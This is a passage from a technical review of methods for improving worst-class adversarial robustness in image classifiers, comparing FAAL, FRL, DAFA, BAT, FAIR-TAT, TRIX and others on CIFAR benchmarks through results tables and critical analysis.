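| TRADES-AWP | 56.18 (25.80) | 49.87 (30.60) | 53.93 (37.00) |
| PGD-AT, small network | 47.38 (12.90) | 45.51 (31.10) | 46.68 (30.10) |
| TRADES, small network | 49.05 (20.70) | 45.10 (28.80) | 47.62 (30.70) |

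Worst-class accuracy improved in every case, usually by 8 to 14 points. The small PGD-AT network gained 18 points because it started low, and the TRADES-AWP network gained only 4.8 points when fine-tuned without AWP. Sampling error on the difference between two worst-class accuracies is at most about 4 points, so all these gains are probably real.

The next table gives clean accuracy in the same format.

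| Starting model | Before | FAAL-AT | FAAL-AT with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07 (69.70) | 86.23 (69.70) | 85.47 (69.40) |
| TRADES | 84.92 (67.00) | 85.96 (75.00) | 85.39 (72.90) |
| MART | 83.62 (67.90) | 83.49 (68.00) | 82.17 (64.00) |
| TRADES-AWP | 85.35 (67.90) | 87.02 (76.30) | 86.75 (74.80) |
| PGD-AT, small network | 82.72 (55.80) | 82.34 (67.80) | 82.08 (66.90) |
| TRADES, small network | 82.54 (66.10) | 83.67 (71.80) | 83.26 (69.40) |

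Fine-tuning with FAAL works less well than training with it from scratch. On the small network, training from scratch with FAAL-AT reached 49.10% on average and 33.7% on the worst class, compared with 45.51% and 31.1% after fine-tuning the PGD-AT checkpoint. Part of this difference probably comes from weight averaging, which Zhang and colleagues used only when training from scratch.

### Is the average preserved?

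The FAAL paper's abstract says that two epochs of fine-tuning are enough "without compromising the overall clean and robust accuracies". The body of the paper makes the weaker claim that fine-tuning doesn't sacrifice too much of either.

The stronger claim holds for clean accuracy when FAAL-AT runs without AWP. Average clean accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, which is within sampling error, and rose by one to two points for the three models that started from TRADES or TRADES-AWP.

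Without AWP, the claim does not hold for robust accuracy. Average robust accuracy fell for all six models, by 1.6 points for the large TRADES network and by 6.3 points for TRADES-AWP. The margin of error on a difference between two averages is at most about 1.4 points, so even the smallest of these losses is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results are better with AWP. Average robust accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points for the large PGD-AT and TRADES networks. MART lost 0.6 points and the small PGD-AT network lost 0.7, both within sampling error. MART also lost 1.5 points of average clean accuracy, which is more than sampling error. The small TRADES network lost 1.4 points of robust accuracy, which is borderline for sampling error. TRADES-AWP, the most robust of the six networks, lost 2.25 points.

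Some classes can also get worse while the average stays the same. For the large TRADES network with AWP, the worst class gained 12.2 points while the average hardly moved, so the other nine classes must have lost almost 13 points between them. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that the best class had an accuracy of 77.1% before and 77.5% after, so the classes in between seem to have lost about a point and a half each.

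### The effect of changing the loss

Many of these runs added class weights and also changed the loss. Fine-tuning a TRADES network with FAAL-AT replaces the TRADES loss with cross-entropy on attacked images. PGD-AT usually gives higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than TRADES, and the fine-tuned networks shifted the same way. The TRADES-AWP network gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 6.3 points of robust accuracy.

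Zhang and colleagues also report fine-tuning with FAAL-TRADES, which makes it possible to partly separate the two effects. The table below shows changes in percentage points, only for runs where fine-tuning used the same loss as the original training and either both stages used AWP or neither did.

| Network | Loss before and during fine-tuning | Average robust | Worst-class robust | Average clean |
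|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | PGD-AT | −1.65 | +11.3 | +0.16 |
| Large | TRADES | −1.16 | +12.9 | −1.13 |
| Large | TRADES with AWP | −2.52 | +7.1 | −1.10 |
| Small | PGD-AT | −1.87 | +18.2 | −0.38 |
| Small | TRADES | −2.63 | +7.6 | −1.16 |

Average robust accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.6 points in all five cases. This is probably a better estimate of the drop to expect from fairer fine-tuning than the 0 points of the best AWP runs or the 6 points of the worst run without AWP. The drop is still worth accepting for anyone who cares about the weakest class, which gained at least seven points each time.

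Zhang and colleagues chose FAAL-AT as the default because FAAL-TRADES lowers average accuracy more in some cases. When they applied FAAL-TRADES to the large PGD-AT network, average clean accuracy fell from 86.07% to 83.02%, and average robust accuracy fell to 50.31%. Worst-class robust accuracy reached 36.5%, with eight more images classified correctly than with FAAL-AT.

### Why AWP may explain the preserved average

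AWP tends to make a network more robust whether or not the classes have different weights. In full training, it raised the large TRADES network's average robust accuracy from 52.51% to 56.18%.

FAAL-AT and FAAL-AT with AWP find their class weights in the same way, so the difference between their results shows roughly what AWP contributes. AWP raised average robust accuracy by 1.66 points for the PGD-AT network, 1.54 for TRADES, 1.68 for MART and 4.06 for TRADES-AWP. For the PGD-AT network, this gain almost exactly cancels the 1.65 points lost with FAAL-AT alone. If AWP would add as much to ordinary fine-tuning, and two more ordinary epochs would otherwise change nothing, the PGD-AT network could have reached 54.1% without any class weights, 1.65 points above the 52.47% it reached using FAAL-AT with AWP.

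This would also explain why the average held up for three of the large networks but not for the fourth, TRADES-AWP. That network was trained with AWP from the start, so fine-tuning brought no new gain to offset the loss.

The results with the TRADES loss weaken this argument. There, AWP lowered the average by 1.4 points for the PGD-AT network, barely changed it for the TRADES and MART networks, and raised it only for the TRADES-AWP network, by 2.3 points. AWP may therefore help much less when the loss already constrains the network strongly, as the TRADES consistency term does, and the network has only two epochs to adjust.

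Zhang and colleagues present AWP as a stronger attack that improves worst-class accuracy without FRL's larger training radii. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for its effect on average accuracy. Adding AWP to FAAL-AT changed worst-class accuracy by 1.2, 0.1, 2.4 and 6.4 points on the large networks, and only the 6.4-point change is clearly larger than sampling error. On the small networks, it lowered worst-class accuracy by one point in one case and raised it by two in the other. Evaluating with PGD also exaggerates the benefit. For the large TRADES network, AWP raised worst-class accuracy from 39.8% to 43.3% under 20-step PGD, but only from 35.3% to 35.4% under AutoAttack.

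### The missing controls

Giving each checkpoint two more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, with the same learning rates and equal class weights, would show how much of the change in the average under FAAL comes from the extra training. The rest would be due to the class weights. Repeating this with AWP would show how much of the preserved average comes from AWP.

Zhang and colleagues ran the first control, but only for one network. They fine-tuned a TRADES model with FAAL-AT at values of $\tau$ from 0, where FAAL-AT is ordinary PGD-AT, to 1. Under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, a larger $\tau$ tended to raise worst-class accuracy and lower average accuracy, which suggests that the class weights reduce average accuracy somewhat. But they show these results only as a graph and without AutoAttack. They also used this sweep to choose 0.5 as the default $\tau$, so the main results may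 be slightly inflated if they made that choice on the test images.

A third useful control would use one fixed set of class weights for both epochs, perhaps the average of the weights that FAAL finds. If this worked equally well, solving for new weights on every batch would be unnecessary.

### CFA and WAT in two epochs

Zhang and colleagues adapted CFA and WAT, which normally train a network from scratch, to fine-tune the large PGD-AT model. They also ran FAAL-AT for longer. All figures are percentages.

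| Method | Epochs | Clean average (worst class) | AutoAttack average (worst class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 86.07 (69.70) | 52.46 (24.40) |
| CFA | 2 | 86.29 (69.50) | 50.57 (24.70) |
| WAT | 2 | 85.30 (68.70) | 53.15 (25.20) |
| FAAL-AT | 2 | 86.23 (69.70) | 50.81 (35.70) |
| FAAL-AT | 4 | 86.56 (75.00) | 50.57 (34.00) |
| FAAL-AT | 6 | 86.64 (74.20) | 50.63 (35.80) |
| FAAL-AT | 8 | 86.32 (73.20) | 50.30 (34.90) |

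CFA and WAT improved the worst class by three and eight images, which is indistinguishable from no change. FAAL-AT improved it by 113.

When fine-tuning is limited to two epochs, the older methods have almost no time to take effect. WAT starts with equal class weights and updates them once per epoch, so only one update happens before the second epoch. At the usual step size of 0.1, that update gives a class whose loss is 0.4 higher than another's exp(0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 1.04 times the other's weight. FAAL, by contrast, can give one class more than half of the total weight in the first batch.

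CFA reacts faster than WAT because it sets its radii directly from the last epoch's accuracy. But most of its gain in full training came from averaging many checkpoints, and two epochs of fine-tuning add at most two. The comparison therefore shows that CFA and WAT don't work in two epochs with their usual settings. It is weak evidence of how they would do with a larger step size or after 20 epochs.

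The WAT run's class weights stayed so close to equal that it was nearly ordinary TRADES fine-tuning, which is the missing control. It reached 53.15% average robust accuracy and 25.2% on the worst class, so extra training alone evidently doesn't fix the weakest class. FAAL-TRADES, starting from the same checkpoint, reached 50.31% and 36.5%. If the two runs used similar learning rates, FAAL's class weights raised worst-class robust accuracy by about 11 points and lowered the average by almost 3.

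CFA's average fell by 1.9 points even though its worst class did not improve, so some of FAAL-AT's similar loss could come from the extra epochs rather than from making the model fairer.

Training with FAAL-AT for more epochs made no clear difference to robustness. Worst-class robust accuracy varied between 34.0% and 35.8% without a trend, a difference of 18 images, and the average stayed within about half a point. The worst class's clean accuracy rose from 69.7% after two epochs to 75.0% after four. Sampling error alone would not explain that rise, but each setting was run only once, and other starting models reached 75% or more in two epochs. Someone who also needs good clean accuracy on weak classes could reasonably try four epochs.

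### FRL over 80 epochs

FRL is the natural comparison, since Xu and colleagues designed it for fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues ran the version that changes both class weights and radii for 80 epochs, with tolerances of 5 and 7 percentage points. The figures are AutoAttack averages, with the worst class in brackets.

| Starting model | FRL, tolerance 5 | FRL, tolerance 7 | FAAL-AT, 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
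| PGD-AT | 46.97 (33.10) | 49.60 (31.70) | 50.81 (35.70) |
| TRADES | 49.97 (35.40) | 51.30 (34.60) | 50.91 (35.30) |
| MART | 49.19 (31.70) | 47.78 (30.30) | 48.63 (34.00) |
| TRADES-AWP | 46.50 (27.70) | 46.53 (28.60) | 49.87 (30.60) |
| PGD-AT, small network | 44.54 (30.70) | 45.57 (30.00) | 45.51 (31.10) |
| TRADES, small network | 44.64 (28.30) | 44.60 (27.90) | 45.10 (28.80) |

Compared with the better FRL run for each model, FAAL-AT leads by at most 2.6 points on the worst class, and FRL is ahead by one image for the large TRADES network. On the small networks, the leads are four and five images. None of these differences is clearly larger than sampling error. FAAL-AT has a clear advantage in average accuracy only for TRADES-AWP, where it scored 3.3 points higher.

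FAAL's lead over FRL is larger with AWP, reaching 8.4 points on the worst class and 7.4 on average for the TRADES-AWP network. But FRL didn't use AWP in these tests. It spent 80 epochs fine-tuning a network that depended on AWP without it, and average robust accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Combining FRL with AWP would make the comparison fairer.

FRL did better than FAAL-AT on one measure, the worst class's clean accuracy. For the large PGD-AT network, FRL's stricter setting raised it from 69.7% to 74.8%, while two epochs of FAAL-AT left it unchanged. FRL limits clean error and boundary error separately, so it can directly target a class's low clean accuracy. The stricter setting also lowered average clean accuracy by 2.8 points.

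The clearest difference between the methods is speed. On the small network, two epochs of FAAL take a little over five minutes, while 80 epochs of FRL take more than three and a half hours. FRL needs more than two epochs because its multipliers grow slowly.

FRL's results vary a lot between papers. On a WideResNet-34-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 35.4% for the worst class after fine-tuning the TRADES model, while Li and Liu measured 28.6%. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, which ran FRL for 100 epochs with the 5-point tolerance, measured 27.4%, slightly below its TRADES baseline of 27.7%. This 8-point range, or 80 images, is far wider than any gap between FRL and FAAL-AT in the table.

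Zhang and colleagues report the best FRL results from each run, which may explain some of the range, since 80 epochs give many checkpoints to choose from. If so, the choice favoured FRL, and FAAL's good results against it aren't due to a weak baseline. The range is still a reason not to read much into single runs.

### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, using the same two epochs and a $\tau$ of 0.05.

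| Method | Clean average (worst class) | AutoAttack average (worst class) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, before | 54.57 (19) | 23.57 (1) |
| FRL, 80 epochs | 52.55 (22) | 21.11 (2) |
| FAAL-AT | 58.50 (21) | 21.91 (2) |
| FAAL-AT with AWP | 58.41 (19) | 23.44 (2) |
| FAAL-TRADES | 54.96 (18) | 22.71 (2) |
| FAAL-TRADES with AWP | 54.90 (18) | 23.25 (2) |

Every method raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1% to 2%, a difference of one test image. These results provide no evidence that fine-tuning helps the weakest class.

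FAAL-AT raised average clean accuracy by almost four points and lowered average robust accuracy by 1.7, while FAAL-TRADES changed each by less than a point. The class weights are much closer to equal at this small $\tau$, so the change of loss probably caused most of the shift under FAAL-AT. Adding AWP raised FAAL-AT's average robust accuracy by about 1.5 points, as it did for three of the large CIFAR-10 networks.

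### A later two-epoch method

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* kept the two-epoch format but replaced FAAL's class weights with a penalty on the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix. This norm measures the matrix's overall size and is high when errors concentrate in a few confusions. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, with worst-class accuracy in brackets. The last two starting models were trained on a million extra images from a generative model.

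| Starting model | Before | FAAL-AT with AWP | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.51 (23.20) | 52.45 (35.40) | 53.46 (36.30) |
| TRADES-AWP, WideResNet-34-10 | 56.18 (25.80) | 53.93 (37.00) | 54.65 (37.00) |
| Generated data, WideResNet-28-10 | 61.04 (33.80) | – | 61.06 (36.30) |
| Generated data, WideResNet-70-16 | 63.34 (35.10) | – | 62.98 (38.60) |

The penalty matched FAAL on the worst class, leading by nine images on one model and by none on the other. Its average robust accuracy was 1.0 and 0.7 points higher, which could be chance. TRADES-AWP again became less robust overall as its weakest class improved, losing 1.5 points of average accuracy with the penalty.

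A faster version of the method builds the confusion matrix from the previous epoch's attacked images. It took 705 seconds per epoch, 6% more than plain TRADES, and scored 53.31% on average and 36.1% on the worst class. The paper has no control with two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning either.

This is not an independent retest of FAAL. The figures for FAAL and FRL are identical to Zhang and colleagues', and Ronghui Mu is an author of both papers. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* doesn't run FAAL. FAAL's fine-tuning results therefore still come only from its inventors' experiments.

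A network can have a high average and still do poorly on its weakest class. Before fine-tuning, the WideResNet-28-10 trained on generated data had an average of 61.04% but only 33.8% on its worst class. The PGD-AT network after FAAL fine-tuning with AWP did slightly better on its worst class (36.9%), although its average was only 52.47%.

Fine-tuning helped these stronger networks less. The worst class gained 2.5 and 3.5 points, or 4.0 and 4.2 with a setting that also penalises narrowly correct predictions, and the average fell by no more than 0.6. Each gain is close to what sampling error could produce, but the worst class also improved in both networks that the paper tested against ℓ2 attacks. Two epochs may also take more computation here. If an epoch covers all the generated images, it is as long as 20 passes through CIFAR-10.

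The paper also found that FAAL and FRL both made the class rankings on training and test images agree less, and lowered the covariance between the two sets of class accuracies. These changes could mean that some classes get too little weight because the network has memorised their training images, but successful fairness training would also produce them. As the classes become more equal, their accuracies vary less, which reduces the covariance, and small differences are enough to change their order. Comparing the training and test accuracy of each class would test for memorisation more directly.

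## Methods that act on pairs of similar classes

Class-level DRO weights each class by its own loss, regardless of which wrong class the network predicts. A robust confusion matrix records those predictions. In the invented example below, each row shows how a network classifies the attacked images of one class.

| True class | Cat | Dog | Automobile | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30% | 55% | 5% | 10% |
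| Dog | 30% | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| Automobile | 2% | 3% | 75% | 20% |
| Truck | 5% | 5% | 20% | 70% |

The network misclassifies 55% of the cats as dogs and only 15% as vehicles. If it misclassified that 55% as trucks instead, the robust error for cats would still be 70%, so a weight that depends only on class errors would stay the same.

Distant classes seem to have little effect on the weakest class's robust error. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a PGD-AT network on CIFAR-10 without automobiles, frogs, ships and trucks. The worst class's robust error was 80.5%, compared with 81.2% when they trained on all ten classes.

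### Moving weight between neighbours

*DAFA* (distance-aware fair adversarial training) takes weight mainly from the classes that a weak class resembles. Training has four steps:

1. Train with ordinary TRADES for the first 70 of 110 epochs.
2. Average the probabilities that the network gives the attacked training images of each class. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability of class $j$ on images of class $i$. A high value means that $i$ resembles $j$, and a high $p_i(i)$ means that class $i$ is easy.
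3. Start every class at a weight $W$ of 1. For each pair of classes, move some weight from the easier one to the harder one.
4. Train for the remaining 40 epochs with the new weights.

If $i$ is the harder class of a pair, the transfer is

$$W_i\leftarrow W_i+\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j),\qquad W_j\leftarrow W_j-\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j).$$

The first factor increases the transfer between similar classes, and the second increases the transfer from easy neighbours. The scale $\lambda$ is 1 on CIFAR-10.

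Suppose the average probabilities equal the shares in the example. Cats are harder than dogs, so a weight of 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 moves from dogs to cats. Only 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 0.04 moves from automobiles to cats. The table shows the weights after all six transfers. For comparison, the last column gives the worst-case weights in a chi-square ball, as in CODAT. These weights use the robust errors as losses and a radius chosen so that cats get the same weight as they do after the transfers.

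| Class | Robust error | DAFA weight | Chi-square weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Dog | 40% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Truck | 30% | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Automobile | 25% | 0.78 | 0.75 |

DRO takes nearly all the weight from the vehicle classes, while DAFA takes most of it from the dog class, which ends up with the lowest weight even though it is the second-weakest class.

In the last 40 epochs, the weights change both the clean term of the TRADES loss and the training radius:

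$$W_y\,L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le W_y\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

With a base radius of 8/255, the radius would be 11.5/255 for cats and 5.9/255 for dogs. The consistency term keeps the same factor $\beta$ for every class, because Wei and colleagues found that a larger factor greatly lowers clean accuracy on hard classes and improves their robustness only a little.

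Taking accuracy from a similar class can do less harm than taking it from a more distant one. Suppose three classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −4, 0 and 3, with boundaries halfway between them. The middle class has an error rate of 9.0%. Moving the right-hand boundary far enough to cut this by two percentage points raises the right-hand class's error rate by 2.6 points. Getting the same gain from the left-hand boundary raises the left-hand class's error rate by 8.8 points, because that boundary has to move further when so few middle-class examples lie beyond it. After the first change, however, the right-hand class has an error rate of 9.3%, compared with 7.0% for the middle class, so it becomes the weakest. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the worst class can change in this way.

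### DAFA's results

Lee and colleagues compared DAFA with earlier methods on a ResNet-18. They used the same training schedule for every method and tested with Adaptive Auto Attack. The figures are robust accuracies in percent, averaged over the last five epochs of three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst | STL-10, average | STL-10, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.80 | 21.3 ± 1.2 | 31.36 | 7.7 ± 1.0 |
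| FRL | 47.62 | 26.5 ± 1.5 | 28.28 | 8.5 ± 0.6 |
| CFA | 48.32 | 27.0 ± 0.4 | 31.36 | 7.9 ± 0.2 |
| WAT | 46.95 | 28.8 ± 1.3 | 28.49 | 7.9 ± 1.6 |
| DAFA | 49.05 | 30.5 ± 1.0 | 29.98 | 10.7 ± 1.3 |

On CIFAR-10, DAFA gained 9.2 points over TRADES on the worst class and lost only 0.8 points in average accuracy. Its 17-image lead over WAT on the worst class could be due to chance, but its 2.1-point lead in average accuracy probably isn't. The 3-point gain on STL-10 is close to the limit of sampling error, though no other method gained even one point there. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, a difference of one image.

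With weight averaging, DAFA no longer lowers average accuracy. In CFA's training setup, TRADES and DAFA with the same ordinary weight averaging both averaged 50.6%, but DAFA reached 30.0% on the worst class, compared with 22.2% for TRADES. On a larger network, WideResNet-28, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy from 26.2% to 34.2% and lowered the average by one point.

Most of the gain comes from the loss weights, which raised worst-class accuracy to 28.1% without any change to the radii. The timing of the calculation hardly matters, since worst-class accuracy stayed between 29.3% and 30.6% whether the weights came from epoch 10, epoch 90 or in between. A single fixed set of weights can work this well, whereas FAAL solves for new weights on every batch.

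Larger radii for weak classes are riskier. In PGD-AT, DAFA's radii alone lowered worst-class robust accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2%, while its loss weights alone raised it to 25.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger radii hurt because PGD-AT never trains on clean images. A network that learns a hard class only from heavily attacked images can assign the region around the clean ones to other classes. Consistent with this, the worst class's clean accuracy fell by almost ten points. When they trained PGD-AT on random points between the clean and attacked images instead, larger radii raised worst-class robust accuracy by about two points. This may explain part of the disagreement between FRL, CFA and DAFA over radii, since Wei and colleagues based their case for smaller radii partly on PGD-AT networks.

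### Attacks that stop at the boundary

Sun and colleagues distinguish two imbalances in the attacks that adversarial training uses. Source-class unfairness means that an attack needs more steps to fool the network on some classes than on others. Target-class unfairness means that the network assigns attacked images to some classes more often than to others. In the four-class example, 38% of all errors are "dog" predictions and 18% are "automobile" predictions.

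Their method, balance adversarial training (BAT), addresses the first imbalance by stopping each attack at the decision boundary. PGD runs for at most ten steps and stops once the network gets the image wrong. The training program keeps the last version that the network got right, $x_c$, and the first that it got wrong, $x_w$. Images that are easy to attack therefore get smaller changes. With $U$ for equal probabilities on all classes, the loss is

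$$L(f_\theta(x_c),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\|f_\theta(x_w)\big)+\alpha\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\|f_\theta(x_c))+\mathrm{KL}(U\|f_\theta(x_w))\big].$$

The first two terms adapt TRADES to the boundary examples. Sun and colleagues add the $\alpha$ terms to even out the targets, but these terms apply to each image separately and pull all its probabilities, including that of the right class, towards equality. They make the network less confident near the boundary whether or not it favours some wrong classes over others.

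Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, BAT had higher average robust accuracy than TRADES (55.5% versus 52.6%) and higher worst-class accuracy (29.7% versus 26.2%). BAT's worst-class accuracy fell to 22.3% when ordinary clean and attacked images replaced the boundary examples, and to 26.1% when the $\alpha$ terms were dropped.

BAT's advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues used a stronger attack. Its results in their tests were close to those of plain TRADES with a small consistency factor.

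| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst | Robust, average | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, factor 6 | 82.0% | 65.7% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| TRADES, factor 1 | 87.8% | 74.7% | 43.7% | 16.0% |
| BAT | 87.2% | 74.0% | 45.9% | 17.8% |

BAT thus seems mainly to trade robustness for clean accuracy, as expected when attacks stop early. It is a reasonable choice when the weakest class's clean accuracy matters most, but so is using a smaller TRADES factor.

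Part of BAT's original lead may also come from its less confident predictions, which give PGD weaker gradients. When Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) switched from PGD to AutoAttack in *FAIR-TAT*, average robust accuracy fell by 5.7 points for BAT and 3.3 for TRADES. But BAT was already behind TRADES under PGD in their tests, so the choice of attack can't explain the whole reversal.

### Choosing the target of an attack

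An ordinary attack is untargeted. It raises the loss on the right class and usually pushes the image towards a similar class. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on one particular wrong class, which the training program selects beforehand. FAIR-TAT (fair targeted adversarial training) uses targeted attacks throughout training and selects the targets according to a false-positive score:

$$\text{score}(j)=\frac{\text{images of other classes that the network takes for } j}{\text{all misclassified images}}.$$

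FAIR-TAT draws each image's target at random from the other classes, with probabilities proportional to these scores. In the example, the scores are 0.38 for dogs, 0.22 for cats, 0.22 for trucks and 0.18 for automobiles. Cat and truck images therefore each have a 49% chance of getting "dog" as their target. But "dog" accounts for 79% of the errors on cats and only 17% of those on trucks. The scores measure how often the network wrongly predicts each class overall, but not which pairs of classes it confuses, so FAIR-TAT uses less information than DAFA.

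The rule still pushes some images towards classes that an untargeted attack would rarely choose. Medi and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks on similar classes push the decision boundary away from distinctive classes, making those classes even more robust. Targeting distinctive classes as well should counteract this. FAIR-TAT also uses CFA's perturbation radii, which are smaller for weak classes.

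The table gives average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with the worst class in brackets, for the last checkpoint of a PreActResNet-18.

| Starting method | Without FAIR-TAT | With FAIR-TAT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.7% (15.4%) | 45.0% (18.7%) |
| PGD-AT with CFA | 47.4% (19.3%) | 47.0% (24.1%) |
| TRADES | 49.8% (18.7%) | 48.6% (20.8%) |
| TRADES with CFA | 50.3% (21.3%) | 49.8% (24.0%) |

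The worst class improved in all four cases, although only the 4.8-point gain is clearly larger than sampling error. In the same tests, WAT reached 24.3% on the worst class, slightly more than any version here, with an average of 45.9%. FAIR-TAT improved worst-class clean accuracy more, from 67.3% to 73.7% with PGD-AT and from 62.9% to 68.1% with TRADES. Much of this improvement probably comes from training on targeted attacks, which are usually weaker than untargeted ones.

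On CIFAR-100, Medi and colleagues report that average accuracy on the worst 10% of classes, which cover 1,000 test images, rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with TRADES. This is more than sampling error would explain and is one of the few measurable gains on this dataset. Some of the baseline runs look unreliable, though, because adding weight averaging to TRADES cut its average robust accuracy from 25.9% to 14.9%, and weight averaging normally raises it.

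### Mixing targeted and untargeted attacks

*TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025) uses untargeted attacks on classes with an above-average DAFA weight and targeted attacks, with random targets, on the rest. It reserves the stronger, untargeted attacks for weak classes on the premise that only those classes need them to become robust. TRIX also keeps DAFA's loss weights and larger radii for weak classes, but calculates the weights from predictions on clean images.

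A low DAFA weight doesn't always mean that a class is strong. If the weights matched those in the four-class example, cats and trucks would get untargeted attacks, and automobiles and dogs would get targeted ones. Dogs, the second-weakest class, would count as strong because so much of their weight had moved to cats, so they would train against the weaker attack and with the smallest radius.

Medi and colleagues ran the combinations separately on CIFAR-10. The table gives worst-class robust accuracy under PGD.

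| Class-specific settings | Untargeted attacks only | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Radii | 31.2% | 30.7% |
| Radii and loss weights (DAFA, TRIX) | 36.5% | 38.9% |

DAFA's settings added about ten points with either choice of attack, while mixing the attacks changed the result by −0.5 to +2.4 points and lowered the average by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Under Adaptive Auto Attack, TRIX again led DAFA on the worst class by about 2.4 points, 32.7% to 30.2%. That gap is larger than the variation between training runs would suggest, but it could still reflect the choice of test images, since all the runs used the same 1,000 per class. On STL-10, the two methods were within half a point.

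### Penalising the confusion matrix

*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* adds a penalty on the errors in the confusion matrix instead of changing class weights. Setting the matrix's correct predictions to zero gives a matrix $E$, in which each class's entries add up to its robust error. The largest sum is the worst-class error, which is 0.70 in the example.

The spectral norm $\|E\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It is at least as large as the length of any class's list of errors, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. A list of $C-1$ numbers can't add up to more than $\sqrt{C-1}$ times its length, so

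$$\text{worst-class error}=\max_i\sum_j E_{ij}\;\le\;\sqrt{C-1}\;\|E\|_2.$$

The norm in the example is 0.57, which gives an upper limit of 0.99. With ten classes, the limit exceeds 1 whenever the norm is above one third.

The paper extends this inequality to new data with a PAC-Bayesian theorem, a type of result that bounds test error by training error plus a measure of how much the network's weights depend on the training data. The theorem's bound for ℓ2 attacks has an extra term that includes the product of the norms of all the layers and grows with the network's depth and width. For a deep network, such a term is usually so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee of accuracy, though the theorem still gives a reason to try the penalty.

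Training also needs a gradient, which a matrix of counts doesn't provide, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves every prediction the same. Replacing the counts with average probabilities makes the matrix smooth. The gradient of the norm with respect to entry $E_{ij}$ is then $u_iv_j$, where $u$ and $v$ are the matrix's leading singular vectors, the pair of directions along which it stretches most. In the example, this is 0.94 for cats mistaken for dogs, 0.22 for cats mistaken for trucks and only 0.003 for dogs mistaken for cats. A small training step would therefore concentrate on cats mistaken for dogs, which is more specific than any weight on a whole class.

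The norm can also fall without helping the weakest class. If the errors on cats were spread evenly over the other three classes, the norm would drop from 0.57 to 0.46, but the robust error for cats would still be 70%. The penalty still works in practice, at least when fine-tuning, where it matched FAAL on the worst class and had a slightly higher average.

### Comparison with class-level DRO

The closest comparison between DAFA and FAAL uses two sets of results with almost the same TRADES baseline, about 49% average accuracy and 20.5% accuracy on the worst class. With weight averaging, DAFA reached 50.6% on average and 30.0% on the worst class, while FAAL-TRADES reached 48.5% and 33.6%. Zhang and colleagues report FAAL's best checkpoint, whereas Lee and colleagues average DAFA's results over the last five epochs, so FAAL's lead on the worst class may be smaller than it looks.

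DAFA's better average could come from taking weight from similar classes, as Lee and colleagues argue, or from milder weights. With $\lambda$ at 1, no class can have a weight above 2, or 20% of the total on CIFAR-10, whereas FAAL can give one class 57%. A control that gave cats the same weight as DAFA does but took it equally from the other nine classes would help separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report one. When they measured similarity using the network's internal features instead of its predicted probabilities, the result was almost the same (29.6% on the worst class). This shows that the choice of similarity measure matters little, but it doesn't show how much similarity itself contributes.

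The ranking of the pair-based methods depends heavily on who ran the tests. The table gives worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with TRADES as the base for every method.

| Method | *DAFA* (last five epochs, three runs) | *TRIX* (last five epochs, five runs) | *FAIR-TAT* (last checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 21.3% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| BAT | 17.6% | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| CFA | 27.0% | 26.9% | 21.3% |
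| WAT | 28.8% | 28.8% | 24.3% |
| FAIR-TAT | – | 28.1% | 20.8% |
| DAFA | 30.5% | 30.2% | – |
| TRIX | – | 32.7% | – |

The first two columns use Adaptive Auto Attack and agree closely, so they support a rough ranking. DAFA and TRIX rank highest, BAT ranks below plain TRADES, and WAT, FAIR-TAT and CFA are too close to order. Medi and colleagues also confirmed that DAFA preserves the average, which fell by 0.3 points in their tests, compared with 3.6 for WAT.

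The last column uses standard AutoAttack and a single checkpoint from late in training, after networks have had more time to overfit. WAT scores 4.5 points lower there than in the other two columns, which is more than its lead over CFA in any column. Comparing FAIR-TAT's 20.8% with DAFA's 30.5% therefore exaggerates the gap, which is about two points when the same group tests both. None of the three comparisons includes FAAL, so there is still no direct test of whether information about pairs improves on class-level DRO with a limited ball.

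## Changing the training labels and images

Making soft labels sharper for some classes than for others can also narrow the gap between classes. An ordinary label gives one class a probability of 100%, while a soft label spreads the probability, for example 80% on cat, 15% on dog and the rest on other classes. Most of this work builds on robustness distillation, in which a small network, the student, learns from the soft labels of a larger robust network, the teacher.

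### How a teacher's class gap reaches the student

The basic method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), trains a student $S$ with a fixed teacher $T$ on the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(S_\tau(x),y)+\alpha\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\tau(x'),\,T_\tau(x)\big).$$

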